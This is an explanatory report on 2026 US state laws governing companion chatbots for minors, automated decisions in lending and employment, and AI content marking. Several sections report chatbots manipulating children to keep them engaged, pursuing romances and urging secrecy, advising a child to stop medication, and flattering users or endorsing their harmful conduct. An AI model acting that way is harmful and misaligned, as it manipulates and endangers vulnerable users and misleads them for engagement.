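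Some chatbots have also posed as therapists. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska bar operators from letting a chatbot claim to provide professional mental health care, and Colorado extends the ban to chatbots that pose as lawyers or dietitians.

### Connecticut's rule for users under 18

Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton (2026). From January, an operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 may not provide a companion chatbot without measures, at least as good as industry standards, to stop the chatbot from doing certain things. The text of Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) includes:

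- encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating or illegal use of alcohol and drugs
- discouraging the user from seeking help from a mental health professional or a suitable adult
- taking part in romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction
- offering mental health services, unless developers designed the chatbot for that purpose, follow clinical best practice and meet several other conditions
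- using manipulation to keep the user talking
- maximising engagement in ways that disregard these limits

The operator must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings.

The act spells out what counts as manipulation. If a 14-year-old types that she has to go to bed, the operator must try to prevent the chatbot from replying that it will be lonely without her, that she should keep their friendship secret from her mother, or that she must buy an upgrade to stay friends. The operator must also guard against excessive praise and attempts to isolate her from her family.

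One bad reply would probably not prove a violation, because the act requires preventive measures rather than perfect results. The outcome of a dispute would depend on "industry standards", which the act does not define. If most companies do little, an operator may not have to do much either. It also has a defence if it had reason to believe the user was an adult.

Tobey and colleagues describe a stricter rule, which forbids offering minors any chatbot that is foreseeably capable of the listed harms. The enacted text contains no such test. Almost any chatbot can produce a harmful reply if a user tries hard enough, so the stricter rule might have amounted to a ban on offering chatbots to minors.

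Washington and Oregon ban similar chatbot tactics. Washington's list includes mimicking a romantic partnership and asking for gifts to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska focus on points, badges and other rewards given at unpredictable intervals, a technique common in mobile games.

Colorado's law is vaguer about what operators must do, but its attorney general proposed rules in August to explain "reasonable measures". The office would consider which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the operator had tested them and fixed problems. It took comments until 26 October. Other states may copy these rules, since none has published comparable guidance.

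### How operators find out a user's age

A rule for minors does little if the operator can avoid knowing which users are minors. Washington's rule applies only if the operator has actual knowledge that a user is a minor or aims the chatbot at children. A user who complains about "my ninth-grade teacher" gives the operator a strong hint, but perhaps not actual knowledge. In Connecticut or Oregon, where the operator needs only reason to believe that a user is under 18, the same remark might well be enough.

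Colorado goes further by requiring operators to estimate or obtain every user's age with commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would require age checks before a chatbot could offer many companion features, and users could not pass the check just by stating their age. The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in July.

California instead has a separate law that requires apps to request a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or the app store. Under the 2026 chatbot law, an operator must rely on that information or apply the child protections to everybody. Chatbot companies therefore don't have to run their own age checks, but the method depends on the device having accurate age information. A child who uses a parent's phone may be treated as an adult.

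### California's first law, the veto and the 2026 expansion

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It required operators to have crisis plans for all users. For users they knew to be minors, it also required a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of serious harm. Newsday reported that the industry had argued the bill would take away AI tutors. In his veto message, quoted in California Legislature's *AB 1064*, Newsom objected that the bill would in effect be a ban and promised to work on another one.

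Oregon and Washington soon went further than SB 243. Both states passed their laws in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Morgan Lewis (2026) warned companies that complying with SB 243 would not be enough in those two states, mainly because their laws banned manipulation and SB 243 had no comparable ban.

Meanwhile, the sponsor of the vetoed bill, Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after child-safety groups and others objected that the legislature should write the rules. Legislators then put many of its ideas into SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 as one of 13 laws on children and technology. SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, who had used OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher (2026), in *California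 enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must assess the risks before they release or substantially change a chatbot. They must also set these defaults, which only a parent can change:

- one hour in a single session and two hours a day
- no push notifications
- no memory of earlier conversations, with exceptions for users aged 16 and 17

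If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place, so even a 17-year-old would get two hours a day. Operators must also take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from simulating romance, claiming to have feelings, or flattering users out of proportion to the context.

The law also bars operators from selling personal information from a child's chats or using it to target advertisements. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), makes an exception for labelled advertisements based on the current session. If a girl tells a chatbot that she wants running shoes, for example, the operator may show her a labelled shoe advertisement during that session, but it may not add her interest in running to a profile and use that to choose her advertisements the following week.

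If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. News reports that operators must alert parents slightly overstate this requirement. After a known case of serious self-harm connected to the chats, the operator must inform a parent if practicable.

Industry groups won some changes. The version before an Assembly committee in July would have required yearly audits and let families seek punitive damages. The final law drops punitive damages and requires audits every two years, with the first due by 2029. Companies with under $500 million in revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called an early version "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless amended.

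The new law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for children. It repeals SB 243's special duties to minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties start in July. Until then, operators would apparently owe children little more than they owe adults.

Newsom also signed a temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026). AB 2023, a parallel chatbot bill, never reached him; its supporters set it aside on 30 August, once SB 1119 was close to passing (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026).

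### Evidence of harm, and whether the safeguards help

About half of teenagers have used companion chatbots, with 24% using them at least weekly and 11% daily, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The committee took these figures from a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general and gave no sample size. The figures are old for such a new product, and they depend heavily on whether teenagers count ChatGPT as a companion. Wiener cites a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media in which nearly a third of teenagers found talking with an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking with friends. That may be a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the conversations harm teenagers.

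Parents have provided more direct evidence, which 42 attorneys general cited in a December 2025 letter to AI companies. In the parents' examples, chatbots with adult personas pursued romances with children and told them to hide it, and one chatbot advised a child to stop taking prescribed medication. The committee also lists deaths and attacks that lawsuits or investigators have linked to chatbots. These reports match the conduct that Connecticut and California now restrict, so legislators were addressing real dangers. But neither these reports nor the deaths that sponsors cite are enough to determine how common the harm is.

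The rules on flattery have some experimental support. A study in *Science*, which the committee summarises, found that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. They also trusted such models more, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery. Other research that the committee quotes found benefits, including comfort for lonely or ill people, and found that companion chatbots often supplement human relationships instead of replacing them. A strict time limit could deprive an isolated teenager of these benefits.

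There is little evidence so far on whether the required safeguards work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) called the full effects of chatbots on children unknown, and most of the state laws are not yet in force. The notice that a chatbot is a machine, which every state requires, may be one of the weaker safeguards. According to research quoted by the Assembly committee, users often know that a companion is not a person and become attached anyway. A notice every hour would help a child who mistakes the chatbot for a person, but it probably wouldn't help a lonely child who already knows it is a machine.

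Parental controls apply to a particular account, so a determined user can avoid them by opening another. OpenAI banned the account of an 18-year-old eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and discovered only after the killings that she had a second one. Default limits on a child's device would be harder to evade, although a child could still borrow someone else's.

Colorado, Oregon and Washington will soon make operators publish how many users they referred to crisis services in the previous year, and California's operators start reporting to the state in July 2027. But a referral count doesn't show whether anyone called the crisis line. A high count could result from good detection, many users in distress, or a filter that wrongly flags song lyrics. Researchers would learn more by comparing what distressed teenagers did before and after the safeguards began,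 but few of these laws make the necessary data public.

### Objections over free speech and privacy

The notices are the easiest part to defend under the First Amendment, because they fit *Zauderer*. Limits on what a chatbot may tell a minor are more vulnerable to challenge because they depend on content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not proved that the games caused harm. A chatbot company could point to similarly incomplete evidence that chatbots harm minors.

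States have a good defense of their rules on sexual content, because in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court let Texas require age checks on websites with sexual material that is harmful to minors. They could also defend the rule against chatbots demanding money to continue a friendship as ordinary consumer protection. California's limit on disproportionate flattery looks harder to defend, since companies and judges could easily disagree about how much praise a school essay deserves.

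States can also argue that a chatbot's output is not the company's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death.

Age checks raise a privacy problem for adults too, because an operator cannot identify children without learning something about every user. A company that asks for identity documents may store them alongside intimate conversations. California reduces the problem by using age brackets, and New York's bill would require operators to offer at least one method that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. An operator in California can also avoid age checks by treating all users as children, but few adults would accept a two-hour limit.

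Crisis rules also conflict with privacy. An operator has to monitor conversations to detect a suicidal child, and California makes it keep some of the records for at least three years. A teenager who knows that a parent may get an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot. The law bars an alert that could put the child in serious danger, for instance from an abusive parent, but the operator would have to guess at that danger from a chat.

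The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Newsom to veto a separate law on addictive social media because it thought the law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Chatbot laws could have a similar effect without banning anyone. In California, an operator that excludes children avoids most of SB 1119's duties, and Character.AI had already barred users under 18 after several lawsuits. If many companies exclude children, the effect will be close to the ban that Newsom said he wanted to avoid.

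No one seems to have challenged these chatbot laws in court by September, when Tobey and colleagues described suits against chatbot companies but none against the laws themselves. This is weak evidence that companies accept the laws, since most start in 2027 and a company may wait until just before a law takes effect to sue, as xAI did in Minnesota.

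## Colorado's and Connecticut's broad AI laws

Software can harm people who never talk to it, for example by giving them a low score on a loan application. In 2024 Colorado tried to prevent such harm with a general duty covering most important decisions about people, but the state replaced that duty before it took effect. Connecticut's legislators considered a similar duty, but in 2026 they chose an act with separate rules on many subjects.

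### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A system was a substantial factor if its output helped someone make the decision and could have changed the outcome. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour a protected group.

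Discrimination law mostly works after the event, when someone who suspects discrimination complains and has to prove it. The Colorado act would have made companies check for discrimination beforehand. It would have required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of fair results, so a lender that never checked its software might have broken the law, but one that tested it properly and found nothing wrong would probably have complied even if bias emerged later.

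The act also required deployers to run a risk-management programme and to complete an impact assessment of each system every year and within 90 days of any modification, according to HR Dive. An impact assessment is a written review of what a system is for, what data it uses and whether it may discriminate. A developer that met the act's specific requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state could rebut that presumption, as Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

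The Colorado Sun (2024) contrasted Colorado's act, which applied regardless of a company's intent, with laws against intentional discrimination. Some federal laws already allow claims over disparate impact, which don't require proof of intent, so this difference was limited. But the duty to search for bias before anyone complained was new.

### Polis's objections, the delay and the rewrite

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He hoped it would start a national conversation about AI regulation, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported that, in his letter to legislators, he objected to a "complex compliance regime" and asked them to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect. He also feared that a patchwork of state rules would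 hold back innovation and competition.

The Colorado Technology Association complained that legislators had rushed the bill and that its definition of AI could describe all software. It also objected to the right to appeal, arguing that rejected applicants cannot tell whether discrimination caused the result and so would appeal any decision they disliked. That is probably true, but applicants' inability to detect discrimination is also a good reason to make companies check for it.

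Some consumer advocates were unhappy too. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the Sun that enforcement was too weak and the exemption for small businesses too wide. He still thought the act was as good as he could hope for, given that it originated in model legislation from a company that sells personnel software.

A bill to postpone the act and ease some of its requirements failed in May 2025, according to a later update to *Colorado Lawmakers Pass Bill on Consumer Protection from AI* (Werner, 2024). In a special session that August, legislators moved the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

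Senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and by 9 May it had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The two weeks from introduction to signing were even shorter than the time the technology association had complained about in 2024, but the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation over the text. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, was a main sponsor of both acts.

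### The 2026 act, step by step

The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, to help decide something about a person. This definition is broader than AI and might well cover an old-fashioned scoring formula, but the act excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

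The duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking applicants or recommending one of them. Clerical uses do not count. The 2024 test was broader, requiring only that the output could have changed the result.

A developer that sells a tool for such decisions must tell deployers what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it is known to fail and how a human should review its output. Before using the tool, the deployer must notify the people affected. A prominent public notice, such as a link on an application page, is enough.

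If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to get more information, including the tool's name, its developer and the sources of the data. The person can ask the deployer to correct false data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the power to overturn the decision. They must consider the primary evidence and may not simply defer to the software.

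| Requirement | 2024 act | 2026 act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | None | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after modifications | None | Dropped |
| Public statement of AI systems in use | Deployers | None | Dropped |
| Link between output and decision | Output could alter the outcome | Output affects the outcome | Weakened |
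| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, AI's contribution, data used | Decision and the tool's role; data details on request | Weakened |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Weakened |
| Developers' documentation | Included how they tested for and reduced bias | Uses, training data, known limits, instructions | Weakened |
| Notice that a tool is in use | Yes | Yes; a public notice is enough | Kept |
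| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions | Kept |

The 2026 act goes further in one respect, because it has no exemption for small companies or non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But it exempts most health-care decisions by organisations that federal health privacy law covers, and treats insurers as compliant if they follow a separate Colorado law on their algorithms.

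### A rejected loan under both acts

Suppose Rosa asks a Denver bank for a $12,000 car loan. The bank's scoring tool, bought from a vendor, gives her 52 out of 100, partly because her file wrongly shows a missed payment. A loan officer looks at the score and turns her down.

Unless an exemption applied, the 2024 act would have required the bank to have assessed the tool within the past year. The bank would also have had to tell Rosa that it was using AI, give her the main reasons for the refusal, and let her correct the record of the missed payment and appeal to a human. If the assessment had shown that the tool scored Latino applicants lower than equally reliable white ones, the bank would have had to act or risk a state lawsuit, even if Rosa never suspected a problem.

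Under the 2026 act, the bank posts a notice on its loan page and writes to Rosa within 30 days of refusing her. Federal law already requires lenders to send a notice of refusal, and that letter can include a short statement about the tool and her rights. Rosa asks for her data, finds the missed payment and has the bank correct it.

The bank doesn't have to correct the score, so her chance of getting the loan depends on the human review. A reviewer who looks at her payment records may well decide that 52 was too low. But the bank must offer this review only if it is commercially reasonable, a term the act does not define. A $12,000 loan probably justifies half an hour of an officer's time, while a $200 overdraft might not. The bank would have found it harder to refuse a review under the 2024 test, because a bank can almost always find someone to read a file.

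The 2026 act does not require anyone to check whether the tool treats Latino applicants unfairly. Rosa can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the act confirms that relying on software is not a defence. It also voids any contract that would make the bank or the vendor pay for the other's unlawful discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately because of this clause. But Rosa has seen only one score, and this kind of bias usually shows only when someone compares many scores.

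### The unfinished rules

The act leaves important details to Attorney General Philip Weiser, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the letter to Rosa to give specific reasons. Her credit score and length of employment would be specific enough, but "internal standards" would not. If a score was a principal reason for the refusal, the bank would also have to disclose the score and the data behind it. The draft would restore much of the explanation requirement that the legislature had weakened.

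Weiser's office issued a revised draft on 6 October, and business groups objected to how it treats material influence. If the officer saw Rosa's score and the decision matched it, the draft would presume that the score influenced the decision. The bank could rebut this, for example by showing that the officer had independently reviewed substantial information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", because a careful officer and an accurate tool will often agree. They will, but Rosa cannot know what the officer was thinking and the bank keeps the records, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the bank.

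Crenshaw also wants companies to disclose only categories of data sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies", instead of names. He thinks some companies can't trace every source. But Rosa may need the name so she can ask the company that supplied the false record to correct it too. Otherwise, the next lender will see the same mistake. Crenshaw's narrower proposal, to name only the source that dealt directly with the bank, would mostly address both concerns.

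EPIC, the privacy group that challenged the Federal Trade Commission's statement, said many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Colorado had apparently not published final rules by late November, and the pause in xAI's lawsuit may delay enforcement further.

### Whether the rewrite gutted the law or made it workable

The claim that the rewrite gutted protection against bias is based mainly on what the rewrite removed. The new act omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, which were the parts that dealt with bias directly. The law firm Davis Polk lists all three among the "most controversial elements" left out. The new act relies on rejected applicants to start a challenge, but most will never learn how the software treated other people.

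The evidence of bias that advocates offered was thin. In 2024 they told the Sun that AI was already discriminating in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance premiums, but this didn't show how common the problem was. In its call for a veto, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that nobody had comprehensively analysed whether existing law left a gap. xAI later complained that Colorado's legislature had cited no evidence of harm. Neither argument showed that the tools were fair. The yearly assessments would have given at least the companies and the attorney general some of the missing evidence, but the rewrite removed them.

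Defenders of the rewrite say that an unworkable law protects nobody. Taft reports that many in the technology industry expected the 2024 act to drive companies out of Colorado. The new duties are clearer, since a company can more easily tell whether it sent a letter within 30 days than whether it took reasonable care. The nearly unanimous Senate vote shows that legislators accepted the compromise, but companies may still find it hard to follow. In October, technology and banking groups were still asking for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

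The new act is also broader than the nearest alternative, California's regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day but apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. CCIA (2026), the technology trade association, complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower. If a loan officer knew how to interpret Rosa's score, analysed it with her other records and had the power to ignore it, California's rules would not cover her case, but Colorado's still might.

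"Gutted" therefore seems mostly wrong about individual mistakes, since Rosa still has a reasonable chance of getting a false missed payment corrected. It seems mostly right about bias. If the tool is biased against her, she has little more protection than she had before 2024, apart from learning that the bank used it.

### Connecticut's long route to a deal

Rodriguez told the Sun that a Connecticut bill had influenced his bill, which became Colorado's 2024 act. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, wrote the Connecticut bill. It failed in 2024, reportedly after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. Maroney tried again in 2025 without success.

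Maroney started 2026 with more support. In the first days of the session he held a press conference with Attorney General William Tong, who backed many of the ideas in the new bill, SB 5, according to CT Mirror. Governor Lamont had asked for his own AI bills, which overlapped considerably with Maroney's. Legislators added parts of them to SB 5, which gave Lamont a reason to want the bill to pass.

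Maroney replaced the whole text with an amended version just before the Senate vote on 21 April, PPC Land reported. The Senate passed it 32 to 4 after hours of debate, and the House then passed it 131 to 17, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont signed it in late May.

According to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of Holland & Knight, Connecticut's act does not address algorithmic discrimination, the idea that Colorado had borrowed, and its rules on employment decisions require disclosure but not risk assessments. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), wrote that companies must carry out risk assessments and set up governance programmes. That may be advice on how to prepare rather than a description of the employment rules, because Morrison Foerster (2026) also describes Connecticut's approach as targeted at certain high-risk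 uses.

### One act, many separate laws

Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* counts 39 sections, which take effect between October 2026 and January 2028. Besides the rules on companion chatbots and on notice to workers and applicants, they cover:

- social media
- data that shows where AI-made content came from
- protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers
- notices of layoffs related to AI
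- plans for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could try out AI products under state supervision

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), most of these rules have their own definitions and duties, and the attorney general alone enforces most of them. One advantage of this structure is that a successful challenge to Connecticut's chatbot rules would probably leave the rest of SB 5 in force, whereas xAI could attack most of Colorado's 2024 act through its definition of algorithmic discrimination. Legislators can also amend one part of SB 5 without reopening the others.

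The disadvantage is that the act protects people only where legislators wrote a rule. If Rosa had applied for a loan at a bank in Hartford, SB 5 would apparently have given her no right to an explanation or a review, because its rules on automated decisions cover employment, not lending.

### Marking AI-made content

Developers can follow the 2026 marking rules in Connecticut, Utah and Washington by attaching a record of the tool and time of creation to the file, or by adding a watermark, a pattern in the image itself that people can't see but software can detect. Information about where content came from is called provenance data.

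Suppose someone uses an AI service to make a picture of a flooded high street and posts it as news. If the service attached a record and the social network kept it, a reader could check the picture and learn that AI made it. A screenshot would lose the record, because it creates a new file. A watermark would be more likely to survive, though cropping, compression or deliberate editing can damage it. California already required large AI services to watermark their output, and in September it addressed part of this problem by banning the removal of watermarks.

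These rules will work best on people who aren't trying hard to deceive, because a determined fraudster can run a freely available model on a private computer and turn the marking off. As marks become common, readers may also start to assume unmarked pictures are genuine, which would make the fraudster's pictures more convincing. The rules can still help newsrooms and platforms sort large amounts of ordinary AI content. They can also help people show that their own content came from a camera, if cameras attach records too.

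Utah combined its marking rule with measures against intimate deepfakes. Marking does little for their victims, since a fake nude picture can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake.

Marking rules are probably easier to defend in court than Colorado's 2024 act was, because "AI made this picture" is the kind of plain fact that *Zauderer* lets states require businesses to disclose. Congress is a more serious threat to them than the courts. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced part of California's watermarking law, and on the same reasoning it could have displaced the rules in Connecticut, Utah and Washington wherever they require a developer to build the marking into its model. The FRONTIER Act would probably not have affected any of the four states' rules, since they don't address catastrophic risk.

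## State rules on AI in hiring, discipline and dismissal

Employers use software to screen applicants, set shifts, track output and pick out people to discipline or dismiss. Most state rules cover only some of these uses. In 2026 California went furthest on dismissal, with a law that requires a person to review the software's output before a worker is dismissed. It is less clear how much the reviewer has to do.

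### What the No Robo Bosses Act requires

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 to public and private employers of any size. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers computational processes that give a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. This includes a program that ranks warehouse workers by speed, but not a database that only stores their scans.

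An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

The act doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". If software recommends dismissing a delivery driver for lateness and the company dismisses her without anyone looking at the case, it has relied solely on the software. If a manager checks her delivery records and then adopts the recommendation, the company has probably relied on it primarily. If the manager had already decided to dismiss her over customer complaints, and the software recommended the same outcome, the review duty probably doesn't apply.

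An employer that relies primarily on software for a decision must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, state that a human corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. This description may contain much less than the data itself, for example "late on 14 of 60 deliveries" without the list of deliveries.

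The act also bars employers from using software to infer protected characteristics such as race, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, call the ban on prediction unique and say no other state bans relying solely on software.

Each violation carries a $500 penalty. The state can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), but workers cannot sue under the act. A union contract can waive the whole act if it does so explicitly and itself protects workers from management by algorithm.

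### From the veto to the signature

Newsom vetoed the first version, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. He objected to its broad restrictions and its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to National Law Review's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice* (2025). He also said the bill did not directly address misuse, and he wanted to see first how well California's new regulations on automated decisions worked.

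The table compares the 2026 act with the vetoed text in LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025).

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Advance notice to workers | 30 days before first use | None |
| Notice to job applicants | Yes | None |
| List of systems in use | Yes | None |
| Decisions that need a human | Discipline, termination, deactivation of contractors' accounts | Discipline, termination |
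| Human review after primary reliance | Review the output and compile other relevant information, if any | Corroborate with the system's own data or other information |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
| Customer ratings | Could not be the main input | No rule |
| Burden of proof | No rule | On the employer, once the state shows it used a system |

SB 947 was stronger when introduced. It would have banned software that predicts workers' behaviour or personality and limited the use of individual data to set pay, according to Crowell & Moring. A June version of the California Legislature's *SB 947* required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". On 21 August legislators removed contractors from the bill, so it no longer covers a ride-hailing driver whose account an app closes.

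The California State Senate reports that the Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 on 30 August and the Senate passed it 28 to 10 the next day. Newsom signed it on 30 September, his last day to sign or veto bills before leaving office, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One of the two sets of regulations he had wanted to assess had not yet taken effect, so the bill's narrower text probably did more to change his mind than any evidence about the regulations.

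### Other rules on employment decisions

Since 1 October 2025, California's civil-rights regulations have barred employers from using automated systems to discriminate against applicants or employees. An employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, counts as relevant evidence. The regulations do not cover contractors.

The privacy regulations apply from 1 January 2027, mostly to larger businesses. They cover software that fully or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as hiring, assigning work and dismissal. Businesses must give notice beforehand, explain on request how they used the software, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a human. SB 947 leaves these duties in place. Some California workers will therefore get the advance notice that Newsom rejected in SB 7, but only where software substantially replaces human judgement.

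Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act. An employer breaks the law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge or working conditions. The worker does not have to prove intent. Employers may not use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. For example, a company whose screening tool favours applicants from a few mostly white suburbs can't defend it as a neutral preference for short commutes. Employers must also notify workers that they use AI for these decisions.

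Connecticut's SB 5 requires employers that use employment-related AI systems to tell employees and applicants that they are dealing with AI, according to the AP. An applicant interviewed by a chatbot would learn from the notice that no person was asking the questions, but not whether the chatbot scored her fairly.

Colorado's 2026 act also covers jobs, so a rejected applicant there has much the same rights as a rejected borrower.

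### Fifty approvals an hour

Suppose software in a California warehouse flags Daniel for dismissal because his scanner sat idle for 94 minutes in a week. A conveyor breakdown caused 60 of those minutes, but the software has no record of it. A manager approves fifty such flags an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity, without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at a Baltimore warehouse in roughly thirteen months, out of about 2,500, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). A manager approving fifty dismissals an hour could have approved all 300 in six hours. Amazon later denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system.

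If Daniel's manager clicks "approve" without checking anything else, the company has probably broken SB 947, because nobody corroborated the software's output. It might also have relied solely on the software, since a click adds no judgement. If the manager first opens the scanner log and sees 94 idle minutes, the company could argue that 72 seconds was enough, because the act lets a reviewer corroborate an output with the data that produced it. CDF Labor Law tells employers that the reviewer will need to look at personnel files, evaluations and witness interviews, but the act only lists these as things a reviewer may use.

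The ban on misleading output does not help Daniel much either, because it applies once the reviewer concludes that the output is misleading, and a manager who never asks about the conveyor will not reach that conclusion. An employer therefore has some reason to keep reviews shallow.

The burden of proof helps Daniel, because once the state shows that the company used software for the decision, the company must prove that it complied. A record of fifty approvals an hour would hurt its case. But the clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits termination, apparently because of careless editing, so an employer could argue that it does not cover dismissals for low output.

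| Rule | Does the manager's approval help the employer? | What Daniel would get |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | Perhaps, if the manager checked the log | Notice after the decision; description of his data |
| California privacy regulations | Probably not | Advance notice; explanation; in many cases a way to opt out or appeal |
| California civil-rights regulations | No | A claim, if the flags discriminate |
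| Illinois Human Rights Act | No | Notice of AI use; a claim, if the flags discriminate |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No | At most, disclosure that he is dealing with AI |

The privacy regulations handle this case best. They count a human as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Daniel's manager fails at least the second test, so the company would owe Daniel the full set of duties. The discrimination rules would help only if the software discriminated, for example by counting pregnant workers' extra breaks as idle time. Colorado's act bars a reviewer from simply deferring to the software, but Daniel would have to ask for the review.

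Even a clear violation of SB 947 might cost an employer little. If each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalty for 300 dismissals would be $150,000. An order to reinstate 300 people would be a much stronger deterrent.

### What research finds about human reviewers

In 2019, Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions, according to SmarterArticles. Experiments suggest that reviewers can do this without meaning to.

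In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges were accurate and contradicted it.

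Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly.

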